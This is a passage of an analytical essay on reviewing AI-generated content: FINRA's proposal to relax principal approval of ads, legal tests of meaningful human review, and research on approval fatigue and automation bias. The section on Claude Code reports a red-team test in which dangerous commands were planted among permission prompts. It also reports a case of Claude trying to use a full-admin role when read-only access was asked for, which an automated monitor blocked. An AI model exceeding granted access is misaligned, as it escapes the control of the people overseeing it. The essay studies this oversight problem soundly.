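By these factors, the brokerage's campaign is a strong candidate for approval before use, because it promotes an investment product, an AI tool wrote the text, and a platform tailors what each person sees. A firm that applied the factors honestly would probably still ask its manager to approve the 10,000 fund advertisements beforehand. The proposal would mostly save time on low-risk material, such as a routine notice about a new branch.

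FINRA argues that AI strains the present rule because the speed and volume of AI output make it harder to tell which standard applies to a given message. The standard depends on how widely the message is distributed and whether it recommends or promotes anything. Commenters had also told FINRA that compulsory approval by a principal fits poorly with extensive use of AI to review communications. The argument is plausible, but the notice gives no figures for how many AI-written communications firms produce or how much time their principals spend on them. The filing data do not supply the missing evidence, since 299 filings per firm over three years is only about two a week.

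The content standards would not change, and firms would remain responsible for their communications whether a person or a machine wrote them. A principal would still review retail research reports before use. New firms would still file widely distributed communications at least ten business days before using them, but the one-year period for this would start with their first filing instead of when they join FINRA. New firms now wait 111 business days on average before they file anything, so much of the year passes without any review by FINRA's staff.

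A principal would also still have to approve every communication before the firm files it. Firms must generally file advertisements for a specific mutual fund within ten business days of first use, though there are exclusions, such as those for previously filed material and certain updates to templates. If the brokerage's fund is a mutual fund, a principal would therefore still have to approve each advertisement that isn't excluded. Without any exclusions, this one campaign would produce 10,000 filings, about a sixth of what all US brokerages have to file in a year.

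However, if the firm's procedures did not require approval before use, a principal could approve the advertisements up to ten business days after the public first saw them, which would be closer to ratification than authorisation. A principal who found the false guarantee on the ninth day could take it down, but customers might already have invested because of it. FINRA expects no material loss of investor protection from the new standard, but that expectation depends on firms categorising communications correctly.

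### Responses to the proposal

Comments closed on 11 September 2026. The notice does not change the rule. FINRA would have to file a final version with the SEC, which would invite comments again before deciding. Until the SEC approves a change, principals must keep approving retail communications as before. The process can take years. In February 2017, FINRA first suggested letting brokerages advertise projected returns, and the SEC approved an amendment allowing this only in October 2026, according to Almazora (2026), in *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule*.

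The industry had been asking for looser rules. ThinkAdvisor's *BDs Demand a Revamp of These FINRA Rules* (2025) reported that the marketing and texting rules drew particular criticism in an earlier consultation. The American Securities Association, a trade group, applauded Notice 26-14, according to Targeted News Service. Sean Mannello, who supervises advertising professionally, argued that retail communications do not all carry the same risk and that firms should assign reviewers where review is most useful. This is the best argument for the proposal, because a principal who must approve every harmless post has less time to review advertisements that promise a return.

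But firms would first have to find the risky communications. Matt Collins, who generally supports the proposal, asked whether a firm whose staff produce a lot of AI-generated content must review every piece to rate its risk, or may rely on a documented sampling method. The notice contains no answer. ICFDT (2026), a body that certifies derivatives professionals, maintains that nearly all of the eight factors can be determined by inspection. This is true, but someone still has to inspect the variants, because a language model writing freely will mention past performance in some and not in others. A firm that reads all 10,000 to learn which ones need reading has saved no work. If software does the sorting, nobody will read the risky variants it misses.

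ICFDT is more persuasive about the second factor, the preparer's qualifications. When a model, a prompt and a template produce the text, it is unclear who the preparer is, and ICFDT fears that firms will assess "whoever pressed the button". It wants FINRA to specify that the factor applies to the person who validated the output or supervised the validation, and to have firms record that person's name. It also suggests giving more weight to credentials that an outside body can confirm and withdraw. ICFDT sells such credentials and discloses this interest. Recording who validated the output makes sense even without such credentials, although a name and a certificate do not show that the person had time to review the output.

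Investor advocates and state regulators have also opposed another change to Rule 2210, on projected returns. PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors in disputes with brokers, objected that projections of future returns are misleading in most circumstances. FindKnowDo's *NASAA Calls for Stronger Investor Protections in FINRA Communications Rule Proposal* reports that the North American Securities Administrators Association (NASAA), which represents state regulators, told the SEC it could not support the change unless the text of the rule contained better protections for retail investors. The SEC approved the change anyway. FINRA has answered the critics that firms should send projections only to investors with the resources and expertise to evaluate them, and generally not to a mass audience.

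NASAA's reasoning applies at least as strongly to Notice 26-14, although these objections were not about that notice. The notice would replace a protection in the text of the rule with one that each firm writes for itself. NASAA (2025) had also urged FINRA to keep its modernisation "narrow and targeted", and ending universal approval of retail advertising is hard to describe as narrow. The 69% noncompliance rate among new firms gives this objection some support, because it suggests that inexperienced firms struggle to judge what complies. The requirement that new firms file before use would catch some of their mistakes.

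The SEC recently accepted a similar argument about automation in another area. In September 2026 it approved a FINRA rule change that ends the requirement for principals to approve how investment advisers divide bulk orders among their clients (FINRA, *SEC Greenlights Rule Change on Bulk Investment Adviser Orders Approval*, 2026). FINRA argued that this approval was of limited use in an automated environment and difficult to obtain. The precedent is weak for advertisements, because software can check how an order was divided against the adviser's instructions, whereas deciding whether an advertisement misleads people takes judgement.

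### Supervising the model instead of the message

In one response to the notice, a specialist in model risk argues that the debate over prior approval is misdirected and that firms should supervise the model. A person can sensibly review what another person drafts, but when a model drafts 10,000 messages, reading any one of them achieves little. Before launch, the brokerage would test its generator against a set of the claims that Rule 2210 prohibits. It would then monitor the live output, send high-risk messages to a person and sample the others. People independent of the marketing team would check the arrangement and document its known faults.

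The proposal draws on US bank regulators' guidance on model risk, the danger of loss from relying on a faulty model. In the 2011 version, the Federal Reserve and another regulator told banks to examine whether a model's design is sound, monitor it in use and compare its outputs with actual outcomes. They also called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get the model changed.

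Testing the generator would help the brokerage if the false promises came from the generator. Suppose its language model turns "steady growth" into "guaranteed growth" about once in a thousand attempts. A test run of 10,000 outputs would contain about ten examples, and the firm could correct the cause before launch. If a manager only struck out ten bad advertisements, the model could produce ten more the next day. But if "guaranteed return" came from ten faulty rows in a data file, testing the generator would not reveal the problem, because the software copied the rows correctly. The firm would also have to check the data.

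The proposal also assumes that the firm has access to the model. If Google or Meta runs the generator, the brokerage cannot validate one version and require the platform to keep using it. It may also lack a full record of the advertisements that ran. Another commenter, who used to build compliance systems for a brokerage, pointed out that a firm cannot review a message it never captured. This is a practical difficulty when Google's software can assemble a single search advertisement in 47,280 ways.

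Bank models are also easier to test than advertisements. The 2011 guidance covered models that produce quantitative estimates, such as how many borrowers will default, which the bank can eventually compare with the actual number. A person has to judge whether an advertisement's wording is misleading, so validating the generator still requires human readers, though fewer of them. Regulators' 2026 revision of the guidance excludes generative AI. Brokerages can still copy the methods, but they cannot claim that bank regulators have endorsed them for this purpose.

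Even a well-tested generator makes some errors. A bank can tolerate a model that is wrong at a known rate because it can hold capital against the losses. Rule 2210 does not allow any rate of false claims, so a firm that knows its generator's error rate must still find and remove the advertisements that contain them. Testing can supplement a reviewer's reading of high-risk items but cannot replace it.

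### The one who decides must hear

Rule 2210 specifies who must approve an advertisement but sets no minimum for how closely that person must read it. Courts and lawmakers have said more about what counts as a real review, mostly in disputes about whether an official or company actually considered someone's case. Their tests seldom apply directly to advertisements, but a firm can use them to judge its own sign-off.

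In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), livestock agents at the Kansas City stockyards challenged an order by the Secretary of Agriculture fixing the maximum rates they could charge. They alleged that he had signed it without hearing or reading the evidence, relying on what his staff told him. The Supreme Court ruled that the agents were entitled to have this allegation examined, because the law required a full hearing. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear." An examiner could take the testimony for the Secretary, and competent subordinates could sift and analyse the evidence, but whoever made the decision had to consider and appraise the evidence that justified it.

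Under that standard, assistants could help the brokerage's manager by comparing each advertisement with the fund's documents and listing doubtful phrases, with reasons. The manager would be deciding in the *Morgan* sense if they weighed those reasons, but not if they signed because the assistants seemed satisfied.

The rule in *Morgan* is hard to enforce because the person affected can rarely prove that an official signed without considering the evidence. When the case went back to the lower court, the Secretary, Henry Wallace, had to testify about how he had reached his decision. He had dipped into the bulky record, read the agents' briefs and a transcript of the oral argument, and discussed the findings with his officials. The Supreme Court set the order aside in 1938, but on the ground that the agents had had no fair chance to answer the government's case. In 1941 it said that nobody should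 have questioned Wallace about his reasoning. American courts now seldom allow such questions without strong signs of bad faith.

### When a human review counts in European law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions that include explicit consent. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, a company cannot avoid the article by having an employee click "approve" on every result. Routinely applying the automated result without any real influence on it does not count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

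The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this test to Uber in 2023. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts over suspected fraud flagged by its software, and said that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found that human involvement in the decisions was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had. Uber itself had to produce evidence that the review was more than symbolic, and the fact that people had been involved was not enough.

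A review can also be meaningless because an earlier step has already decided the outcome. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, and the agency gave her only general information. It argued that it made no decisions and only supplied banks with scores. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice reasoned that if the score did not count as a decision, the law would have a gap, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency would not have to.

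*SCHUFA* and *Morgan* are compatible because both allow others to prepare a decision, provided the person at the end still makes it. If a tool labels 9,990 of the brokerage's advertisements "compliant" and the manager passes everything with that label, the reasoning in *SCHUFA* suggests that the tool made the decision when it applied the label. To make the decision, the manager would have to know enough about how the tool assigns labels to disagree with some of them.

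In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. Since February 2026, a decision has counted as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision depended on profiling (the automated assessment of a person's characteristics). The Act does not otherwise define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations about which cases qualify. The Act also permits more automated decisions than the old law did, as long as people can learn about them, contest them and obtain human intervention.

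The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, gave more detail in guidance on AI written under the earlier law. Reviewers should actively check the system's recommendation, weigh it against all available information and consider other relevant factors. They also need the authority and competence to go against it. If they routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they really assessed its output, the regulator may treat the decisions as automated.

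That warning is sensible for decisions on loans or jobs, where a good reviewer will disagree fairly often. It works less well for the brokerage. If 99.9% of the advertisements are sound, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of them, and one who reads nothing will approve 100%. The firm would need other evidence of a real review, such as the time spent on each item or a note of the reasons for approving the doubtful ones.

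Under Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, anyone who uses AI to generate published text that informs the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI produced it. The rule covers a news site that publishes thousands of AI-written election results, but not most advertisements. Disclosure is not required if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Both conditions must hold, so a publisher that accepts responsibility for text nobody examined must still make the disclosure. The first draft of a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission released in December 2025, would have had publishers record who was responsible, how they carried out the review, when they approved the text and which version they approved.

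### Information, competence, time and power

Together, these tests set four conditions for a reviewer, although none of them states all four. One is that the reviewer has enough information. Wallace had to consider the evidence behind his order, and a reviewer under the GDPR should see all the relevant data. A reviewer of an advertisement needs the finished version that customers will see, including any crop or rearrangement, and the facts needed to check it. A manager who reads "No Entry Fee" without access to the fund's list of charges cannot check whether the claim is true.

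The reviewer does not have to verify everything from scratch. According to Almazora, FINRA does not generally expect a brokerage that passes on a fund company's projected returns to check every underlying assumption. The brokerage should evaluate the source, assess whether the available information supports the projection and confirm that the presentation meets the content standards. A manager could treat an AI tool's factual claims in much the same way, though a figure invented by a language model has no source to evaluate.

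Rules test competence more directly than the other conditions, through examinations for principals and questions about reviewers' qualifications, as in the Uber case. Someone who approves AI output needs to know both the product and the tool. An experienced principal may recognise a promissory claim immediately but not know that the software can rearrange approved headlines into a new one.

These rules mostly leave the time needed for review implicit. None sets a number of minutes, but nobody can weigh evidence without time to read it. If the manager has one eight-hour day to review the 10,000 advertisements, each gets 2.9 seconds. Even Jeffrey Stephan, the robo-signer at GMAC, had about a minute for each document. At 30 seconds per advertisement, the brokerage would need 11 people to finish in a day, and Rule 2210 as it stands would require all of them to be registered principals.

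The reviewer also needs the power to change the result. Rule 2210 formally gives a principal this power, since the firm may not use a retail communication without approval. In practice, the power also depends on how the firm arranges the sign-off. If the reviewer can only accept or reject a whole campaign of 10,000 advertisements, stopping ten of them means holding up the other 9,990, and a reviewer with a launch date will be tempted to approve the ten as well.

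## How well people review long streams of items

A reviewer who has enough information, competence, time and power can still approve things without really looking at them. Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's scrutiny as approval requests pile up. Some of the most direct evidence of this comes from programming, where one person may receive dozens or hundreds of permission requests a day from AI tools.

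### The planted command

Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. For most of its history, it asked the user to approve or refuse risky steps before taking them, because a bad command can delete files or publish confidential data.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how well people respond to prompts asking them to approve a command. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated check, in which an AI model reads each command and blocks the risky ones, stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

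The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check did equally well throughout. Fatigue explains only part of the failure, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Some may have been used to clicking "approve" in their ordinary work, trusted the tool, or cared little about files that weren't theirs. The decline may also have more than one cause. People who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, and Anthropic does not report how it chose when to plant the command.

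In 800 cases the software blocked a command that the tester approved, and in six the tester blocked a command that the software allowed. Both must therefore have stopped the same 137 commands and missed the same 110. Adding the testers' judgement to the automated check would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

There are good reasons not to apply these figures directly to the brokerage. The testers had nothing real at stake. A programmer also has to work out what a command would do, whereas a manager can see the words "guaranteed return" on the page, though many false claims are subtler than that. Anthropic was also evaluating its own replacement for the prompts, an automated check that it made the default for many customers a week after publishing the results. The check looked weaker in an earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, where it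 missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had wanted.

These doubts are not enough to reverse the result. Even if the testers would have rejected three times as many dangerous commands with their own files at risk, they would still have approved about 59%.

### Single commands and whole plans

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. That rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, because most commands are harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval before it starts work.

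The contrast suggests that people engage more with a plan than with a single command. A plan comes up for review less often, describes the work in ordinary language, and arrives while changes are still easy to make. For the brokerage, the equivalent might be a one-page list of the claims the advertisements will make and the evidence for each.

However, a user may reject a sound plan because they prefer another design or forgot to mention something, so a rejection doesn't always mean the user caught an error. Anthropic planted no dangerous steps in plans, so there is no detection rate for plans to compare with the 13.6%.

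A good plan can also lead to a bad action. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, which the automated check blocked. A person who had approved a plan to "set up billing access" would have approved the goal without knowing about the role.

Many users had already stopped approving commands one at a time. By June 2026, about half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Most of these rules allowed more than they appeared to. For example, a rule that lets the tool run any Python program lets it do almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval prompts switched off. These users had replaced thousands of separate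 approvals with a single broad one, and may not have realised how much it allowed.

### What developers do instead of reading everything

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it and reviewed the results. They rarely watched it work, perhaps because they mostly gave it small tasks that it finished quickly.

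Many reviewers relied on something easier to read than the code. Some checked the plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Others looked at whether the code passed its tests, or skimmed the agent's summary of its changes. One reviewer argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, nobody would need to read the code. This only works if the tests cover everything that matters, and an agent that misunderstood the task may write tests based on the same misunderstanding.

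After asking the agent to fix one problem, developers felt they had to review everything again, because the agent might have changed other parts too. A manager who sends a batch of advertisements back for rewriting has the same difficulty.

Some developers did read everything when the stakes were high. One approved every line of code that formed part of a larger system, because colleagues would make decisions based on that developer's understanding of it, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. A third reviewed every line of a feature they shipped in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They thought the code "looked legit" but admitted to being no judge of Go, so reading every line was a weak check because they could not reliably recognise a mistake.

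The interviews, held in mid-2025, record what developers said they did and give no error rates. Agents have since taken on longer tasks, which makes approving each step even harder. In a report on managing AI agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) conclude that people cannot approve every action in a long chain. They recommend that people make decisions at chosen points, depending on how risky an action is and whether it can be undone.

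### Batch denials at Cigna

Approval of each item can also be mainly a formality. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how the American health insurer Cigna rejected certain claims. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system compared each treatment with a list of the conditions for which Cigna would pay for it. Former employees said that company doctors then rejected the mismatched claims in batches, without opening the patients' files.

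Internal records showed that doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 of these denials in two months of 2022, or about 100 hours in total. That average is less than half the 2.9 seconds that the brokerage's manager would have for each advertisement in a one-day review.

Alan Muney, who led the system's development, said it let Cigna cheaply identify claims it had a right to deny. If the list is medically sound and the codes on the claim are correct, a doctor who opens the file may have nothing to add. This is an argument for approving the list itself, and it would make the doctor's signature on each denial a formality.

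One patient's appeal shows what reviewers can miss when they work from a list. Cigna refused to pay for Nick van Terheyden's $350 vitamin D test. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although the purpose of the test was to find one. An outside doctor then read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. One reversal isn't enough to estimate an error rate, but appeals could have revealed only a small share of the mistakes, because Cigna expected just 5% of patients to appeal.

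Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said the system was meant to speed up payment. It denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a statement quoted by Hilton in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, the company said that only "a small subset of services" went through PxDx. In court papers, Cigna (2025) has also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), it calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and maintains that doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

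Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed their claim for the unpaid benefits and removed half of the named plaintiffs, but let the others argue that Cigna had breached its duties to them. Cigna had argued that it complied with its health plans because doctors used the system. The plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary, and Drozd rejected the idea that an algorithm could make that decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button", Courthouse News reported.

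That ruling assumed the patients' allegations were true, and no court has yet determined how the doctors actually worked. Two named plaintiffs remained in August 2026. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides proposed a schedule that runs until March 2027 for arguing whether the case can proceed as a class action.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

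Even when employers take no shortcuts, reviewers of a long stream miss a larger share of the items they are looking for when those items are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in cluttered images, much as airport screeners look for weapons in bags. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. After many images with nothing to find, people stop searching sooner and become less willing to report a target.

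Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff showed in 2007 that the effect of rarity on misses almost vanished when volunteers could correct their last answer, so some misses were only hasty key presses. Wolfe's group then found that in harder searches people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves.

The effect also appears among experts at work. Karla Evans and colleagues (2013) slipped 50 mammograms showing cancer into a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists later reviewed the same cases in a session where half the mammograms showed cancer, they missed 12%.

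The brokerage's bad advertisements, at ten in 10,000, are rarer than the targets in Wolfe's experiment. Mitroff and Adam Biggs (2014) studied targets about that rare using data from millions of rounds of a mobile game about airport screening. Players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%. These rates may not apply to advertisements, because a false promise in a short advertisement is easier to see than a knife in a full suitcase. But if the manager missed 30% of bad advertisements, three of the ten would go out on average, and the chance of catching all ten would be 0.7^10, or about 3%. Staying alert is much easier for reviewers at FINRA, who find fault with about one filing in ten.

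One remedy is to make errors less rare. Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that people missed fewer targets after short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, but also raised more false alarms. The brokerage could mix 20 deliberately faulty advertisements into the batch and remove them before launch. If the manager found 14, the firm could estimate that the review catches about 70% of errors of that kind. With only 20 planted advertisements, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%, but the estimate would still be better evidence of a real review than the share of advertisements the manager approved.

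### Agreeing with the machine

Reviewers often see a machine's verdict, such as "compliant", alongside the item. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on such a verdict instead of checking. It leads people to overlook problems the machine did not flag and to follow its incorrect advice.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated the first of these errors in 1999 with students on a simulated flying task. Some of the students had a computer aid that usually alerted them to important events. When the aid gave no alert, these students noticed the event 59% of the time, while students with no aid noticed 97% of the same events.

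Experience reduces bias toward AI suggestions but does not remove it. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists mammograms along with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly.

Skitka and her colleagues found in 2000 that people followed wrong advice less often and overlooked fewer unflagged problems when they had to answer for the accuracy of their decisions. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but they still overlooked problems that the machine had not flagged. Adding a second person did not help, so a firm should not assume that two signatures are much safer than one. Naito notes in *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) that explanations of the machine's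 reasoning often fail to reduce the bias. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) had more success with designs that made people think first, for example by having them decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, though participants liked these designs less.

The brokerage could hide the "compliant" labels until the manager has recorded a judgement on each advertisement. That takes as long as reviewing without the tool, so it suits a few hundred advertisements better than 10,000.

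### When asking about more items lowers safety

If scrutiny declines with every request, an additional question has a cost. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled this cost for a coding agent that either runs an action without asking or sends it to a human reviewer. In the model, the reviewer catches every dangerous action at first. Once the reviews exceed a certain number, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each further review, until it reaches 20%. If the decline starts after 25 reviews, the chance at the 45th is

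1 − 0.02 × (45 − 25) = 0.6

or 60%. Suppose now that ten dangerous actions are due to come up while the reviewer is tiring. Adding one more question near the start pushes each of them back a place and costs two percentage points each time. On average the reviewer then catches 0.2 fewer of them. If the added question concerns an action that has only a 10% chance of being dangerous, asking it gains at most 0.1 catches. The reviewer has looked at more actions and caught fewer dangerous ones.

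Turan ran the model on 125 actions, chosen to include many hard cases:

| Reviews before the decline starts | Safest share to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending everything was worse than sending a well-chosen part, though much better than sending nothing, when every dangerous action would get through.

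Turan's result follows from an assumed, not measured, rate at which the reviewer tires. The formula leaves out rest breaks and second reviewers, either of which would restore some attention. It also assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands from the start. The testers did get worse during a session, which fits Turan's general idea. But the real test would be to compare people who received many prompts with people who received only the important ones, and Anthropic did not do this.

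### Limiting what reaches the reviewer

Naito starts from a simpler condition. Let V be the number of items that arrive, L the time it takes to review one properly, and C the reviewer's available time. Real review is possible only if

V × L ≤ C

The brokerage's 10,000 advertisements take 83 hours to read properly, so a manager can get through fewer than half of them in a 40-hour week and must either skip the rest or read everything faster. Naito cites evidence from patent offices that reading faster lowers the quality of review. Examiners whose promotions cut their time per application searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

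Hiring more reviewers helps only for a while if the volume keeps compounding. When the total reviewing load grows by 30% a year, doubling a fixed capacity delays the overload by

ln 2 / ln 1.3 ≈ 2.6 years

Cutting the growth rate to 15% would nearly double the time remaining before overload. Naito therefore proposes capping the load that institutions such as patent offices and journals admit for review. They would estimate the load from countable features, such as pages and references, so that nobody has to judge the content first. Work above the cap might have to wait. In simulations, the cap delayed overload by a median of three years compared with improving supervision alone, but the parameters were assumptions. Naito presents the proposal as a way to gain time.

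Naito notes that in 2026 the preprint server arXiv restricted each submitter to two papers a month. The total can still grow under this limit if more people submit.

The brokerage has an easier problem, because it decides how many advertisements to make. A manager who spends 30 seconds on each can read 960 in eight hours, so the firm could ask the tool for 900. It would lose some of the benefit of testing thousands of versions, but it should have to show that this benefit outweighs being able to read what it publishes.

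### Where reading each item still works

This evidence does not suggest that people are bad at reviewing in general. The radiologists caught most of the cancers, and did even better when cancers were common. The outside doctor who read van Terheyden's record found what Cigna's list had missed. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user after its automated check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

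Reviewing every item is most likely to work when the items are few, varied and consequential. A short list leaves the reviewer time to think. Variety matters because someone who has just read 40 nearly identical advertisements will be tempted to approve the next one because it resembles the others, although researchers have tested this less directly than the effects of fatigue and rarity. When an error would be serious, one item is worth several minutes of review, and the reviewer has a reason to care about the decision.

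The brokerage could create these conditions for part of its campaign. Suppose software picks out the 200 advertisements that contain the words "returns", "risk" or "guarantee", and all ten false promises are among them. Errors then make up 5% of what the manager reads instead of 0.1%, and at two minutes each the reading takes less than seven hours. But this works only if the software finds every false promise. The search would miss an advertisement that used only the slogan "You can't lose", and nobody would read it before launch.

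## Approving a template

A manager who reviews a template can sometimes learn what every advertisement will contain, including those a word search would not flag. This requires knowing the fixed wording and everything that may go into the slots. For example, a manager can read one sentence and a list of 40 fund names in a couple of minutes and learn the content of 40 advertisements. But many templates restrict the wording less than this.

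### When one approval reaches every variant

Approving a template amounts to approving each advertisement made from it if three conditions hold:

1. The approver has seen all the fixed text, laid out as customers will see it.
2. Each slot has a known set of permitted values, and the software rejects anything else.
3. No permitted combination changes the meaning, in the sense of making a claim that the approver had not accepted.

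A template is closed if the approver could list or describe beforehand every value its slots can take, and open otherwise. "[Fund] returned [number]% in the year to [date]" is closed. The manager doesn't have to read every value, because "the fund's published one-year return" describes them well enough. Restricting the slot to numbers would also have stopped the ten faulty rows in the brokerage's data file, because "guaranteed return" is not a number.

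Even a closed template can produce a false statement if its fixed words make a claim about the value. If inflation is 3%, "We beat inflation again: [number]%" is true when the fund returns 8% and false when it returns 1%. The manager could restrict the slot to returns above inflation or remove the claim. Fixed text can also go out of date. "Returns of 8% last year" may be accurate in December and false in January, because "last year" then refers to a different year.

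Now suppose the template reads "Why savers choose us: [sentence]", and a language model writes the sentence. The manager may have read the prompt and 50 examples, but nobody has a list of the sentences that could appear. With only ten plausible choices for each word, the model could write a trillion different twelve-word sentences. A list of banned phrases removes some of these and leaves the rest unchecked. The range of possible sentences can also change while the template stays the same. Sarthak Gupta (2026), the model-risk specialist who wants firms to supervise the model instead of the message, points out that generative models drift as developers update them and prompts change.

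A template can use AI and still be closed, for example if software picks one of 40 approved sentences for each customer. It becomes open if an employee can type anything into a slot. Canada's Pharmaceutical Advertising Advisory Board (PAAB), which reviews drug advertising, restricts what drug companies' representatives can type. Its *Advisory on the Use of Open Text Fields in APS* allows free text only for greetings and practical details such as the time of a meeting. Representatives may not add a message about a product, even if PAAB has already accepted the same message elsewhere. The company must train them and audit what they write.

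### FINRA's line between an update and a new advertisement

American brokerages already work with a rule that separates filling a slot from writing something new. Under the text of Rule 2210, FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public*, a firm that has filed a template need not file the later versions if the changes are limited to:

- more recent statistics or other information that is not narrative;
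- narrative that makes no predictions and describes market events during the period covered;
- factual changes in what a fund holds;
- narrative taken from documents that the fund has filed with the SEC.

"Bond prices fell in the third quarter" would qualify, but "bond prices should recover by spring" would not.

Until January 2017 the exclusion covered only statistics and other non-narrative updates. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 16-41* explains that FINRA expanded it because staff who reviewed updated fact sheets found that narrative of these limited kinds rarely put investors at significant risk. The notice bases this on the staff's experience and gives no figures. It also warns firms that take updates from an outside data provider to get assurances that the data is of good quality and consistent with the SEC filings.

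FINRA's FAQ on the rule includes an example with fact sheets. A mutual fund often has several share classes, which hold the same investments but charge different fees. A firm wants to produce a sheet for each class of every fund in a family, and within each fund the sheets differ only in sales charges, fees and performance. The firm may file the sheets for all the classes of one fund, then just one sheet for each of the other funds, provided that they follow the same format. With 20 funds of five classes each, it would file 24 sheets (5 + 19) instead of 100. It should tell FINRA that it is relying on the exclusion.

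A related exclusion covers any communication that a firm has already filed and reuses without material change. FINRA does not count a new colour scheme or a layout that adjusts to a phone as a material change. A firm may also replace a fund's old name with its new one, or add the ten-year performance line that SEC rules require once a fund is old enough, and none of these changes alters the existing claims.

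If the brokerage made its 10,000 advertisements by putting current figures into a template it had filed, it would have nothing more to file. If a language model wrote a new sales pitch for each one, the template exclusion would not apply, however similar the results looked. Advertisements in which a model paraphrased the fund's SEC documents would be harder to classify. The information would come from a permitted source, but the paraphrase could turn "seeks to preserve capital" into "preserves capital", so copying the original words is safer.

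Both exclusions apply only to filing. A principal must still approve each retail communication, and the rule has no matching exception for versions of an approved template. FINRA's list of harmless updates is a good test of whether a variant has strayed from its template, but variants that pass still need a principal's approval. The filing rules are stricter for video, since a firm that had to file a television advertisement and sent in a draft or storyboard must also file the finished film.

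### Parts, combinations and final forms in Britain

British drug companies may not issue promotional material for a prescription medicine until one named person has certified its final form, "to which no subsequent amendments will be made". The wording comes from *Clause 8* of the industry's code of practice, which the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA) enforces. The signatory must be a doctor or pharmacist registered in the UK (or a dentist, for dental products) and cannot be the person who developed the material. The signatory certifies that they have examined the final form and believe it is fair, truthful and consistent with the medicine's licence, so the certificate is a full attestation. If the material is still in use after two years, the company must have it certified again, which gives someone a chance to notice fixed text that is no longer true.

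Content that software assembles on the spot has no single final form. For websites and other "dynamic" material, the *ABPI Code of Practice* (2024) requires each item to comply on its own. Signatories must consider the context in which the item will appear but need not certify every possible combination. In *When certifying dynamic content what should be considered by signatories?*, the PMCPA adds that the company is responsible for all possible viewing scenarios.

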